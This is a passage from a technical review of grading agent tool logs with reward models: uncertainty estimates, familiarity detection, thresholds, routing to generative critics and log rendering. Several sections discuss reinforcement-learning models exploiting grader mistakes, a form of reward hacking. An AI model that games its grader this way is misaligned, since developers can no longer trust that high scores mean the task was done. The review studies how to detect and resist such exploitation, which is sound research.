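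| Translated part | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Detection AUC | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 14.5 | – | – |
| Prompts | 70.3 | 10.8 | 0.63 | 71.5 |
| Responses | 65.7 | 20.0 | 0.73 | 71.5 |
| Both | 64.4 | 19.8 | 0.77 | 60.2 |

Translating the responses hurt the grader more than translating the prompts, and was also easier to detect, as measured by AUC. Both results probably arose because this grader's scores depended much more on the response than on the prompt. Even completely random prompts lowered its accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The energy score uses only the grader's outputs, so it can't detect a change that hardly affects them. Detection was weak overall, since it missed most of the translated pairs at the threshold in the table.

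LeVine and colleagues also damaged the text gradually by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. With light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the grader became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence dropped too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text, though they acknowledge that heavy damage may make the original labels invalid. Translation had about the same effect as damaging 15% of the words. A grader's confidence may therefore be most misleading on inputs that are only somewhat unfamiliar. Readable tool logs could well be such inputs, but the experiment didn't include any.

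### Learning what is familiar

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained graders to score their training data and also to predict its next token. A response counts as supported if the grader gives every token a probability above a minimum, 0.0001 in the main experiments. They sorted responses from three reinforcement learning runs into supported and unsupported, and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. A larger reward model supplied the correct verdicts.

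The graders were right on 71.6% to 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.1% to 62.3% of the pairs with unsupported ones. This is good evidence that lack of support is related to grader error. However, unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and by then the model may also have learned to exploit the grader. That exploitation, which a genuine tool log wouldn't involve, may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

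The rule is also too strict for long inputs, because a single token below the minimum is enough to fail one. If one token in 1,000 falls below the minimum by chance, about 74% of 300-token answers would count as supported, but only about 2% of 4,000-token logs. Logs also contain booking numbers and timestamps, which are improbable whether the log is correct or faulty. The share of improbable tokens would be a fairer measure for logs.

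Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs requires examples of them, which a developer may not have yet. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B write these examples in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. For text from a quite different field, the model first wrote a few seed examples, then used them to guide the rest.

The researchers tested the idea on a public grader with 7 billion parameters that was right on 98.0% of the chat pairs in RewardBench but only 58.0% of the reasoning pairs, which consist of mathematics and code. They left the grader unchanged and added a single layer that classifies its features as chat or reasoning. The layer correctly classified 94.8% of real test items when trained on synthetic reasoning text, compared with 95.2% when trained on real reasoning text.

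Synthetic examples therefore worked almost as well as real ones, but mathematics and code are easy to tell from chat. In a separate test, Abbas and colleagues trained a detector of harmful text and set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs. The detector accepted none of the mathematics problems, but it accepted 56% and 66% of the text in two sets of harmful material from unfamiliar categories. The energy score did worse, accepting 47% of the mathematics problems and about 93% of each harmful set.

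The reasoning flag correlates with the grader's errors only because Abbas and colleagues chose the two categories by accuracy. Even so, discarding all reasoning pairs would lose the 58% that the grader judged correctly.

### Comparing uncertainty methods for graders

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods that give each score r an uncertainty u. The grader then reports an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width.

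- **Ensemble of heads.** Twenty small networks compute scores from the features of one frozen language model, and u is the standard deviation of their scores.
- **Ensemble of adapters.** Eight sets of added weights each modify all layers of the language model, and u is again the standard deviation.
- **Dropout.** The score depends on how much more probable a response is under a fine-tuned model than under the original. The program computes it 20 times, each time switching off a random part of the final features, and takes the standard deviation.
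- **Bayesian linear head.** A single linear layer computes the score, and u reflects how precisely the training pairs determine its weights.

A verdict counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. To rank the methods, the study rewards confident correct verdicts and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2 F) − CF / (F + 0.2 T)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. For the 500 invented tool logs, T is 330 and F is 170. If 200 of the right verdicts and 40 of the wrong ones were confident, the score would be 0.55 − 0.17 = 0.38.

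The study trained graders on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The graders started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 graders with up to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

No method was best in every setting. The starting model and its size mattered most. Starting from a Skywork grader gave higher accuracy and more confident correct verdicts than starting from a general model. The Bayesian head was best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads on one dataset. With general Qwen3 models, both did worse than the adapters and dropout, which fine-tune the language model instead of relying on its existing features. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

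Calibration differed less, with an expected calibration error typically below 0.10. A similar measure for the ends of the intervals was typically below 0.04, although the ensemble of heads did much worse on this second measure with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Small models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they didn't. These figures make calibration look better than it was, because the study chose its settings partly for good calibration on validation data, and the interval measure penalizes only intervals that are too narrow, so a uselessly wide interval gets a perfect score.

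RewardBench contains no tool logs, and the study excluded pairs longer than 2,048 tokens, so it doesn't show which method would work best on agent runs. But the formula for the Bayesian head helps explain what a new format does to uncertainty:

u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), where H = sum over training pairs of (z_better − z_worse)(z_better − z_worse)ᵀ + λI

This resembles a Mahalanobis distance, but apart from λI, a small constant term that keeps H invertible, H depends only on the differences between the two responses in each training pair. Both responses normally share a format, so any feature that marks the format cancels out, and training provides almost no information about its weight.

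Suppose there are two features, one for quality and one for "this is JSON". If the two items in each of 100 training pairs differ by 1 in quality and have the same format, and λ is 1, then H is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 for quality and 1 for format.

| Input | Features (quality, JSON) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One chat answer | (1, 0) | √(1/101) = 0.10 |
| One tool log | (1, 1) | √(1/101 + 1) = 1.00 |
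| Difference between two tool logs | (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0) | √(1/101) = 0.10 |

A single log's score is ten times as uncertain as a chat answer's, but comparing two logs is no more uncertain than comparing two chat answers. *RewardUQ* computes an interval for each score separately, so the two logs' intervals could still overlap. A developer comparing two artifacts in the same new format should therefore compute the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. The same applies to ensembles, whose members may disagree about how high logs score overall but agree on which log is better. This approach assumes that the quality feature works the same way in JSON as in chat, which only a format test can confirm.

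### Graders that share a mistake

Agreement among graders is weak evidence that they are right if they all learned from the same data. Suppose five graders have all learned to reward a courteous, confident ending. One booking log has the wrong date and ends with a cheerful confirmation, while another has the right date and ends with "Done". All five score the log with the wrong date higher by about the same margin, so a detector that measures their disagreement doesn't flag the logs, and adding more graders of the same kind wouldn't change that.

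In reinforcement learning experiments, Dai and colleagues combined four graders that differed only in their random seed. They either used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty when the graders disagreed. Neither method reliably stopped the model from exploiting the graders. Dai and colleagues think this is because all four can overrate the same unfamiliar responses. The heads in *RewardUQ* share even more, because they all use the features of one frozen model. If those features don't represent a mismatch between two dates, no head can detect it.

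Disagreement between graders can still reveal extreme cases. Bukharin and colleagues trained two graders on the same preferences with different seeds, then measured how their disagreement correlated with scores from the stronger model that had supplied the labels. For ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. For strange responses that one grader scored high, it was −0.70. But the strange responses came from a model trained to find text that one grader scored high and the other low, so that sample was selected for large disagreement. For an ordinary batch of tool logs, the correlation might be closer to −0.05.

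Graders with different training data and base models should rely on fewer of the same cues, but they will still agree on a wrong verdict if the rendering has dropped the requested date.

### Can an added estimate show where a model is competent?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that an uncertainty estimate added to a fitted model can't, in general, determine whether the training data settle a new question. The answer depends on the rule that generated the data. Distance from the training data and disagreement between models are calculated without that rule, so they can't distinguish a distant question that the data settle from one that they leave open.

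The main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²). Neural networks were trained on 1,200 points in part of a ring, then tested on points farther from the center. Because the function repeats, anyone who knows the formula can answer 56.3% of these distant queries from values inside the training range. Yet these answerable queries were farther from the training points than the others, with an average distance of 1.16 against 0.82. Six networks also disagreed more about them, by 0.78 against 0.57. Distance and disagreement therefore both tended to flag the answerable queries instead of the others, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.67 in the wrong direction.

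Something similar could happen with tool logs. Checking a booked date against a requested one is the same task in JSON as in chat. A grader that actually compares the dates could judge very unfamiliar logs correctly, but a distance detector would still discard its verdicts.

But the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the argument does. The networks were about equally wrong on both groups, with average errors of 4.43 on the answerable queries and 4.21 on the rest, so a detector attached to them would have been right to reject every query. Rejecting the answerable queries is a mistake only for a system that has found the formula. More worrying for graders, the networks' disagreement was only about a quarter of their error. In another experiment it was 9% of the error, because all the networks extended the curve in the same wrong direction.

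An estimate that fails in general can still work in a particular setting. The support test separated more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones without an exact rule for quality. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 estimators on four tasks with three older language models to see whether high uncertainty coincided with unsupported or incorrect answers. Many worked fairly well on short factual questions, but few did on answers based on a supplied document.

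Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers needn't look unusual, since they come from the same model as the right ones. Similarly, a single wrong date hardly changes how a booking log looks overall. The reasoning seems to apply to graders too, although these models were answering questions.

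The best estimator also depended on the task. For the same model, estimator rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13. For one combination of model and task, the answer's token count had an AUC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 estimators. Developers should include length as a baseline and choose a detector by testing it on labelled examples of the new format, not by its results on chat.

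### Setting a threshold

Labelled examples also show how many verdicts a developer can keep at a tolerable error rate. The procedure works with any signal that orders verdicts from most to least trustworthy, such as an ensemble's disagreement about the difference between two scores:

1. Label a random sample of pairs in the new format.
2. Run the grader on them, and record whether each verdict is right and how uncertain the signal is.
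3. Sort the verdicts from least to most uncertain.
4. For each possible threshold, compute the coverage (the share of verdicts kept) and the error rate among the kept verdicts.
5. Choose the highest coverage with an acceptable error rate, and check it on a fresh labelled sample.

Suppose the developer labels another 200 pairs of tool logs, and the grader judges 132 of them correctly. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the signal ranked every correct verdict ahead of every incorrect one.

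| Verdicts kept | Coverage (%) | Wrong | Error (%) | Error with perfect order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 150 | 75 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 200 | 100 | 68 | 34 | 34 |

If the developer can accept 15% errors, the threshold should go after the hundredth verdict. In the batch of 500 logs, this would keep about 250 verdicts, of which about 212 would be right and 38 wrong. The developer could discard the rest or send them to a more expensive grader. Flagging every log would keep none of the 330 correct verdicts.

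The signal doesn't have to be calibrated, because only the order of the verdicts matters. An overconfident grader can still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong. Agnimo and colleagues summarize how good the order is with the prediction-rejection ratio, which compares areas under the curve of accuracy against coverage:

ratio = (area for the signal − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

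A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than discarding verdicts at random, and a negative value is worse than random. Averaging the table's four rows roughly approximates the areas and gives errors of 20.25% for the signal, 34% for a random order and 11.5% for a perfect one. The ratio is (34 − 20.25) / (34 − 11.5), or 0.61. A detector that only separates logs from chat would score about 0 on these pairs, because it gives them all the same flag.

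Such a detector can still help with a mixed batch if most errors are in the unfamiliar part. Abbas and colleagues plotted error against coverage for a classifier of toxic comments that received both familiar and unfamiliar text. At 80% coverage, their synthetic-data detector had removed 60% of the unfamiliar items, and the error rate had dropped noticeably. The energy score barely reduced the error rate.

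With two hundred labels, the estimated error rates are still quite uncertain. If 15 of 100 kept verdicts are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%. Even at the strictest threshold in the table, with 4 errors in 50, the true rate could plausibly be 19%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best also makes the result look better than it is, so the final check needs fresh labels. The developer should repeat the check after any change to the agent or the rendering, because either can change how many verdicts are wrong and which ones the signal detects.

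## Choosing between a scalar grader and a generative critic

When a verdict is too uncertain to keep, a developer can get another from a grader that uses more compute, usually a generative critic. The developer could also use the critic for every case, or for none. The choice depends on how accurate each grader is in the new format and how the scores will be used.

The main advantage of a critic is that its prompt can explain the format. For the booking log, the prompt could explain what "ok" means and tell the critic to compare the booked date with the requested one. Such instructions don't always work, but telling a judge to check each step helped in *trajectory-judge*. A critic can also quote the line with the wrong date, and a program can check that the line appears in the log. With tools, the critic can also check the calendar.

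A scalar grader normally gives the same text the same score every time, and it needs much less computation. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter grader that outputs only a number on 11,943 pairs in 518 seconds. Also sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, increased the time to 5,642 seconds. The difference in computation is even greater than the difference in time, because DeepSeek-R1 is far larger. On a poster about the same work, Xu and colleagues estimate that a reasoning judge often writes more than 1,000 tokens per verdict, while a scalar grader uses about as much computation as generating one token.

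Neither scalar graders nor generative critics are always more accurate. On tool logs, the best judge and the best scalar grader were almost equally accurate, and pairwise judges did very badly on the longest inputs. Harmless changes to the text also cause errors in generative graders.

### Two kinds of grader with the same training data

Most comparisons use graders trained on different data. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a scalar and a generative grader on the same 400,000 preference pairs, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative grader reads both responses and assigns probabilities to the letters A and B. It doesn't write reasons, so any advantage it has can't come from reasoning at length.

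The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent. The familiar pairs come from the same dataset as the training data. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Grader | Familiar pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar, regularized | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain scalar grader scored higher than the generative grader on familiar pairs and lower on both unfamiliar sets. Its lead of 2.5 points on 1,000 familiar pairs could be chance, although a 3-billion-parameter version had a similar lead. The generative grader's lead of 5.9 points on RewardBench is more convincing, because the benchmark has about 3,000 pairs and the lead appears in all four categories. GRAM is a generative grader with an extra stage of training, in which it learns to write pairs of responses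 before it is trained on any preference labels.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the scalar grader overfits because its loss gives a strong signal and a capable language model can reduce that loss by learning shortcuts. The generative grader has a harder task, since it must handle an instruction and two responses in one text, and this variety may force it to learn something more general. Results for the regularized scalar grader partly support this explanation. It is also trained to generate text, which limits overfitting, and it did better than the plain scalar grader on all three sets. But the same change made the 3-billion-parameter grader worse.

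The comparison also varies both the type of grader and how the responses are presented. The generative grader is given both responses together, while the scalar grader scores each one separately, and having both may make small differences easier to detect. The unfamiliar sets contain other questions and answers rather than logs or diffs, so the result doesn't show which type of grader works better on a new format.

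Better training data can outweigh the difference between scalar graders and generative critics. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar grader at 93.1% on RewardBench and GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, at 86.7%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether graders notice small errors despite distracting differences in style, a 70-billion-parameter critic scored 82.7% and the best scalar grader 73.8%. On JudgeBench, which emphasizes reasoning, that scalar grader scored 70.2% and the critic 60.0%.

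### Measuring distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues combined a grader that uses little compute with a judge that uses much more. The grader reads the prompt and both responses in one pass and outputs a single number, p, which is positive if the grader rates the first response higher. They trained it on 6,766 pairs of chat answers, showing it each pair in both orders to prevent position bias.

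They chose a pairwise grader because a preference between two answers doesn't contain the arbitrary constant in single scores, so its uncertainty is easier to define.

To measure uncertainty, they used a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which needs only one model and one pass per pair. It works as follows:

1. During training, spectral normalization limits how much certain layers can magnify differences between inputs. This helps keep distances between the model's internal states in line with differences between the texts.
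2. The program takes the internal state h at the last token and converts it into D features, φ(h) = √(2s²/D) · cos(Wh + b). The numbers in W and b are random and never change, and s sets the scale. Similar states get similar features.
3. A trained layer β combines the features into a raw preference, g = φᵀβ.
4. After training, the program goes through the training pairs once more and computes a matrix Σ from Σ⁻¹ = τI + sum over pairs of q(1 − q)φφᵀ. Here q is the probability that the grader gives to the first response, and τ is a small constant. Every pair makes the grader more certain about inputs with similar features.
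5. For a new pair, the uncertainty is u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where λ is a scaling factor, and the final preference is p = g / u.

If the new pair resembles many training pairs, φᵀΣφ is close to zero and u is close to 1. A pair far from the training data has a larger u, which moves the preference p towards zero. With g = 2 and u = 1, the grader gives the first response a probability of 0.88. With u = 1.4, p falls to 1.43 and the probability to 0.81. The grader still prefers the same response, because dividing by u can't change the sign.

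Xu and colleagues route on u rather than on how close g is to zero. When two answers are about equally good, g is small, and a better judge can't help much. A high u means the grader has seen little relevant training data, which a judge with broader training may make up for.

The Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* uses the difference between two responses' features, so a format they share cancels out. SNGP uses features of the whole pair, so two JSON logs would probably look far from every chat pair even if one log is obviously better. With SNGP and a threshold chosen on chat data, the router might send nearly every pair of logs to the judge. The developer should choose the threshold on labelled logs instead.

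### What routing can gain

If u is at or below a threshold, the system uses the grader's p. Otherwise it uses the judge, which outputs a win, loss, or tie for the first response. A win becomes a large fixed preference, log((1 − ε) / ε) for a small ε, a loss becomes the negative of that value, and a tie becomes zero. With ε = 0.05, a win counts as 2.94.

In a hypothetical example, a router sends the 250 most uncertain of 1,000 pairs to a critic. The scalar grader is right on 92% of the other pairs and 58% of the routed ones.

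| | Right on 750 kept pairs | Right on 250 routed pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar grader alone | 690 | 145 | 83.5% |
| With a critic that is 80% right on routed pairs | 690 | 200 | 89.0% |
| With a critic that is 58% right on routed pairs | 690 | 145 | 83.5% |

The gain is

share routed × (critic's accuracy on routed pairs − scalar grader's accuracy on routed pairs)

which is 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.58), or 5.5 points, for the better critic. The other critic adds nothing, and one that only guessed would cost 2 points. The critic's average accuracy over all pairs doesn't appear in the formula. A critic that is right on 85% of all pairs could still be right on only 58% of the routed ones, for instance if many of those logs omit the requested date.

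The developer therefore needs labels for the routed pairs specifically. With 100 labeled pairs, a measured advantage of 22 points would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. If a critic's verdict costs 50 times as much as the scalar grader's, routing a quarter of the pairs to the critic costs 13.5 times as much as using the scalar grader alone.

### Results on benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested their router on RewardBench and RM-Bench, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. They compared the router with one that sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

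| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge (%) | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent (%) | Accuracy, random pairs sent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 1.9 | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| | 9.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 24.1 | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| | 42.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | 100 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 2.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| | 10.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 26.7 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 44.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
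| | 100 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Routing by uncertainty was better at every share. Sending 26.7% of the RM-Bench pairs to the judge added 8.6 points, so by the formula above the judge was about 32 points more accurate than the grader on those pairs, compared with 20 points over all pairs. Routing therefore selected pairs on which the judge was especially useful, even though u was only weakly correlated with the grader's accuracy (rank correlation of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench).

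On RewardBench, 42.5% of the calls to the judge yielded 4.3 of the 5 points it could add. On RM-Bench, 44.1% of the calls yielded only 13.9 of 20.1 points, because the grader also made many mistakes on pairs that looked familiar. Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, while safety, where the grader was already 91.2% accurate, gained only 1.5 points.

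The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so comparing routers by number of calls slightly overstates the method's advantage. The uncertainty router still did better in the same time, reaching 90.6% on RewardBench in about 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% for the random router.

### Results in training

The same system can provide rewards for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model in training writes four answers, and the grader or judge compares every pair. An answer's advantage is its average preference over the other three:

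A₁ = [ p(1, 2) + p(1, 3) + p(1, 4) ] / 3

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The formula uses only differences between answers, so the system never has to score an answer on its own.

Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on three chat benchmarks, in which language models judge the answers.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
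|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5 | 22.31 | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| 9.0%, uncertain | 28.9 | 26.34 | 7.63 |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7 | 25.14 | 7.41 |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. Training with the scalar grader alone raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points, and routing 18.3% of the pairs to the judge added 1.7 more. Randomly routing 6.4% lowered the score by 1.6 points, even though the judge is more accurate than the grader. Either mixing the two kinds of preference at random does harm, or differences of this size are partly noise. Uncertainty routing beat random routing in eight of the nine comparisons in the table, so it probably helps a little.

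### When a critic should reason at length

A critic doesn't have to reason at length every time. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of the same small Qwen3 models. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to verify steps. It helped less on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made the verdict worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Judging a tool log is probably more like judging mathematics, since the judge has to compare dates and trace calls, but the study didn't test this.

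CAMEL uses the critic's own confidence to decide. A 14-billion-parameter model first picks a letter, and the program computes

c = | log P(A) − log P(B) |

If c is at least 5, meaning one letter is at least about 148 times as probable as the other, the model keeps its first verdict. Otherwise it writes out a reassessment and then gives a final verdict. In training, Zhu and colleagues forced the first verdict to be A in one copy of each example and B in another, so that the model would learn to correct itself instead of repeating its first choice.

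| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Reconsiders when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always reconsiders | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Reconsidering only when unsure gained 4.3 of the 6.1 available points. A model trained without forced first verdicts averaged 82.7% when it always reconsidered, almost the same as CAMEL's 82.9%, although Zhu and colleagues call those verdicts crucial.

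*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between samples to decide when a model should reason. The model first answers five times without reasoning, under different sampling settings. If at least four answers agree, the system accepts that answer. If not, the model writes several reasoned answers, and a small scorer picks the best. On a set of mathematics problems, 58% needed no reasoning, and accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 75.2% when the model always reasoned. The paper claims a 62% reduction in response time, but its detailed results show a drop from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, which is 35%.

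Both signals can fail in a new format. A critic that misinterprets the "ok" in a booking log may give a wrong judgment with high confidence, and all five samples may repeat the mistake. Neither method would then flag the log for further review. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold may need adjusting for specialized subjects.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate router, RACER, which doesn't rely on the critic's confidence. It reads a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses and decides whether the critic should reason, subject to a limit on average cost. To prepare for changes in the data, it trains on a pessimistic version of its own examples. When it estimates accuracy, it gives each example a weight proportional to

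exp( (average reward − reward) / τ )

where the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With τ = 1, a misjudged pair counts about 2.7 times as much as a correctly judged one. For the cost limit, RACER similarly gives more weight to expensive examples.

When limited to four times the compute of judging without reasoning, RACER was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of three other routers, averaged over three benchmarks. Part of this lead may come from using more compute. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, RACER used 3.9 times as much as judging without reasoning, while its closest competitor used 3.4 times as much.

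The reweighting can prepare a router for a different mix of familiar inputs, such as more hard mathematics. But it only changes how much each training example counts, so a developer who wants to use RACER on tool logs needs to include some in the training data.

### Critics that can look for evidence

A critic with tools can look up facts missing from the log. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on 516 agent runs that involved web search, files and databases, or office software. For all but the web search runs, a program replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could then inspect.

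The measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. If half of the runs succeeded, a judge that approved every run would score 66.7.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | – |

Tools added about 13 points to both models that had them. For GPT-5-mini, the gain was 31 points on presentations but only 2 on one type of database. This makes sense, because it's hard to tell from a record of clicks what the finished slide looks like, while a database log already shows the commands. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools beat the best judge without them, but GPT-5-mini with tools did not.

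Gathering more evidence helped more than reasoning for longer. With tools, GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with reasoning than without it. Allowing more rounds of tool use improved DeepSeek's results on every type of task in that experiment. In the booking agent's case, the critic would learn more from checking the calendar once than from analyzing the word "ok" at length. The critic should have read-only access so that it can't change the state it is checking.

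Tools can also help with calculations. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to check mathematical solutions in two directions, with Python available for both. The forward check follows the steps from the problem to the answer, and the backward check tests whether the answer satisfies every condition in the problem.

When the critic chose among 128 solutions to each problem in the MATH500 test, 79.0% of its choices were correct. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar grader reached 53.8%, and the best process reward model reached 70.2%. But the critic's base model reached 72.4% just by reasoning in writing, so most of the critic's lead over the scalar grader came from reasoning rather than from the two checks or the tools. The critic also beat its base model on a programming benchmark, 70.9% to 57.1%.

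The full critic used an average of 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per solution, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. It called a tool an average of only 1.6 times per solution, so most of the compute went to generating text. Checking in only one direction roughly halved the compute.

### Scores that an agent will train against

If the score will be used in training, the grader also has to withstand an agent that exploits its mistakes. Having the grader select from many answers is a milder test of this. Wang and colleagues had their graders choose among up to 244 answers and measured the quality of the choices with a separate reward model. Beyond roughly 50 answers, quality fell for the ordinary scalar and generative graders, while GRAM largely avoided the decline. Using an ordinary generative grader therefore does not guarantee protection against exploitation.

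Critics that reason may be harder to exploit than scalar graders. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) argue that scalar graders are easy to exploit because they don't reason. They report that training against a reasoning critic produced better models than training against a scalar grader in mathematics, physics and instruction following. The critic worked best when it was also trained on-policy, and it then beat a larger model that was only prompted. But these results are indirect evidence that the critic was exploited less, because it may simply have been more accurate from the start.

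### A decision procedure

A developer can choose a grader for a new format in six steps:

1. Check that the rendering contains the evidence. If the requested date is missing, restore it or give a critic the tools to find it.
2. Label a few hundred pairs in the new format and run both graders on them. If the scalar grader is about as accurate as the critic and nobody needs reasons, use the scalar grader.
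3. Compare accuracy separately on the longest runs. If a pairwise critic fails on them, have it rate one run at a time and measure again, or leave those runs to the scalar grader.
4. If the critic is clearly better, work out what it would cost for all expected verdicts. If that is too much, route the uncertain ones, with a threshold chosen on the new format. Keep the router only if the critic beats the scalar grader on the routed pairs and the router beats random selection.
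5. If someone has to act on a verdict, for example by correcting a booking, use a critic at least for the runs that the scalar grader marks down. Have a program check that every line it quotes is in the log.
6. If the score will be a training reward, test how well the grader ranks several attempts at the same task, not just whether it picks the best one. Label new samples as training proceeds, and stop when accuracy on the agent's latest outputs starts to fall.

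## Adapting the input or retraining the grader

If no available grader is good enough in a new format, a developer can change the text that the grader reads or retrain the grader. Changing the text usually takes only a script, so it makes sense to try that first. Retraining takes new data and sometimes a lot of computing. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, used 128 accelerator chips to train a grader of coding runs, and the main stage alone took about 533 hours.

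### Converting to one fixed rendering

Agent programs record the same action in very different ways. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes one coding agent that stores its actions in a flat list and another that stores them in a tree. It converts both records into the same layout. A developer can convert every artifact this way before the grader reads it.

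*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hermes function-calling standard, which lists the available tools in the system message and puts tool descriptions, calls and responses in separate pairs of tags. *ACLArena* (2026) uses a very similar convention from the Qwen3 models, so a critic built on a Qwen3 model has probably already been trained on the layout.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) uses a universal template that labels each part of a run in ordinary words, such as "Tool Result", instead of special markers. The template was designed for comparing language models that have not yet had assistant training, not as input for a grader. The table shows one call from the booking agent in a common original format and in both standards.

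| Rendering | The call |
|---|---|
| Original record | `{"role": "assistant", "content": "", "tool_calls": [{"id": "call_x7Q2", "type": "function", "function": {"name": "book_room", "arguments": "{\"room\": 4, \"date\": \"2026-03-21\"}"}}]}` |
| Hermes standard | `{"name": "book_room", "arguments": {"room": 4, "date": "2026-03-21"}}`, between an opening and a closing tag |
| Universal template | `Assistant (tool call): {"type": "function", "function": {"name": "book_room", "arguments": "{\"room\": 4, \"date\": \"2026-03-21\"}"}}` |

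The backslashes remain in the last row because Yu and colleagues measure how well a model predicts the exact text of a call. A grader doesn't need the backslashes, so a developer can remove them by unpacking the arguments.

If a grader was trained only on chat, its training data may include neither standard. For that grader, the script could write a plain sentence such as "The agent called book_room for room 4 on 2026-03-21, and the tool returned ok." The format test can show which rendering works best. A format's popularity is a poor guide, because many fixed formats serve purposes other than grading. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025), for example, reduces runs to actions and observations so that developers can combine datasets for training agents.

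### What conversion leaves broken, and what it can break

Conversion changes how the evidence is presented. It can't give a grader the ability to compare two dates or restore a fact that the log never recorded, and it can drop evidence that the log contained.

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a renderer that kept the text of every message but left out the separate field that holds the tool calls. In the booking log, a judge would see the request, an "ok" and "Booking complete", but not the date the agent booked. The study's repaired version adds each call after the text of its message, but still omits the names and identifiers that link tool results to calls.

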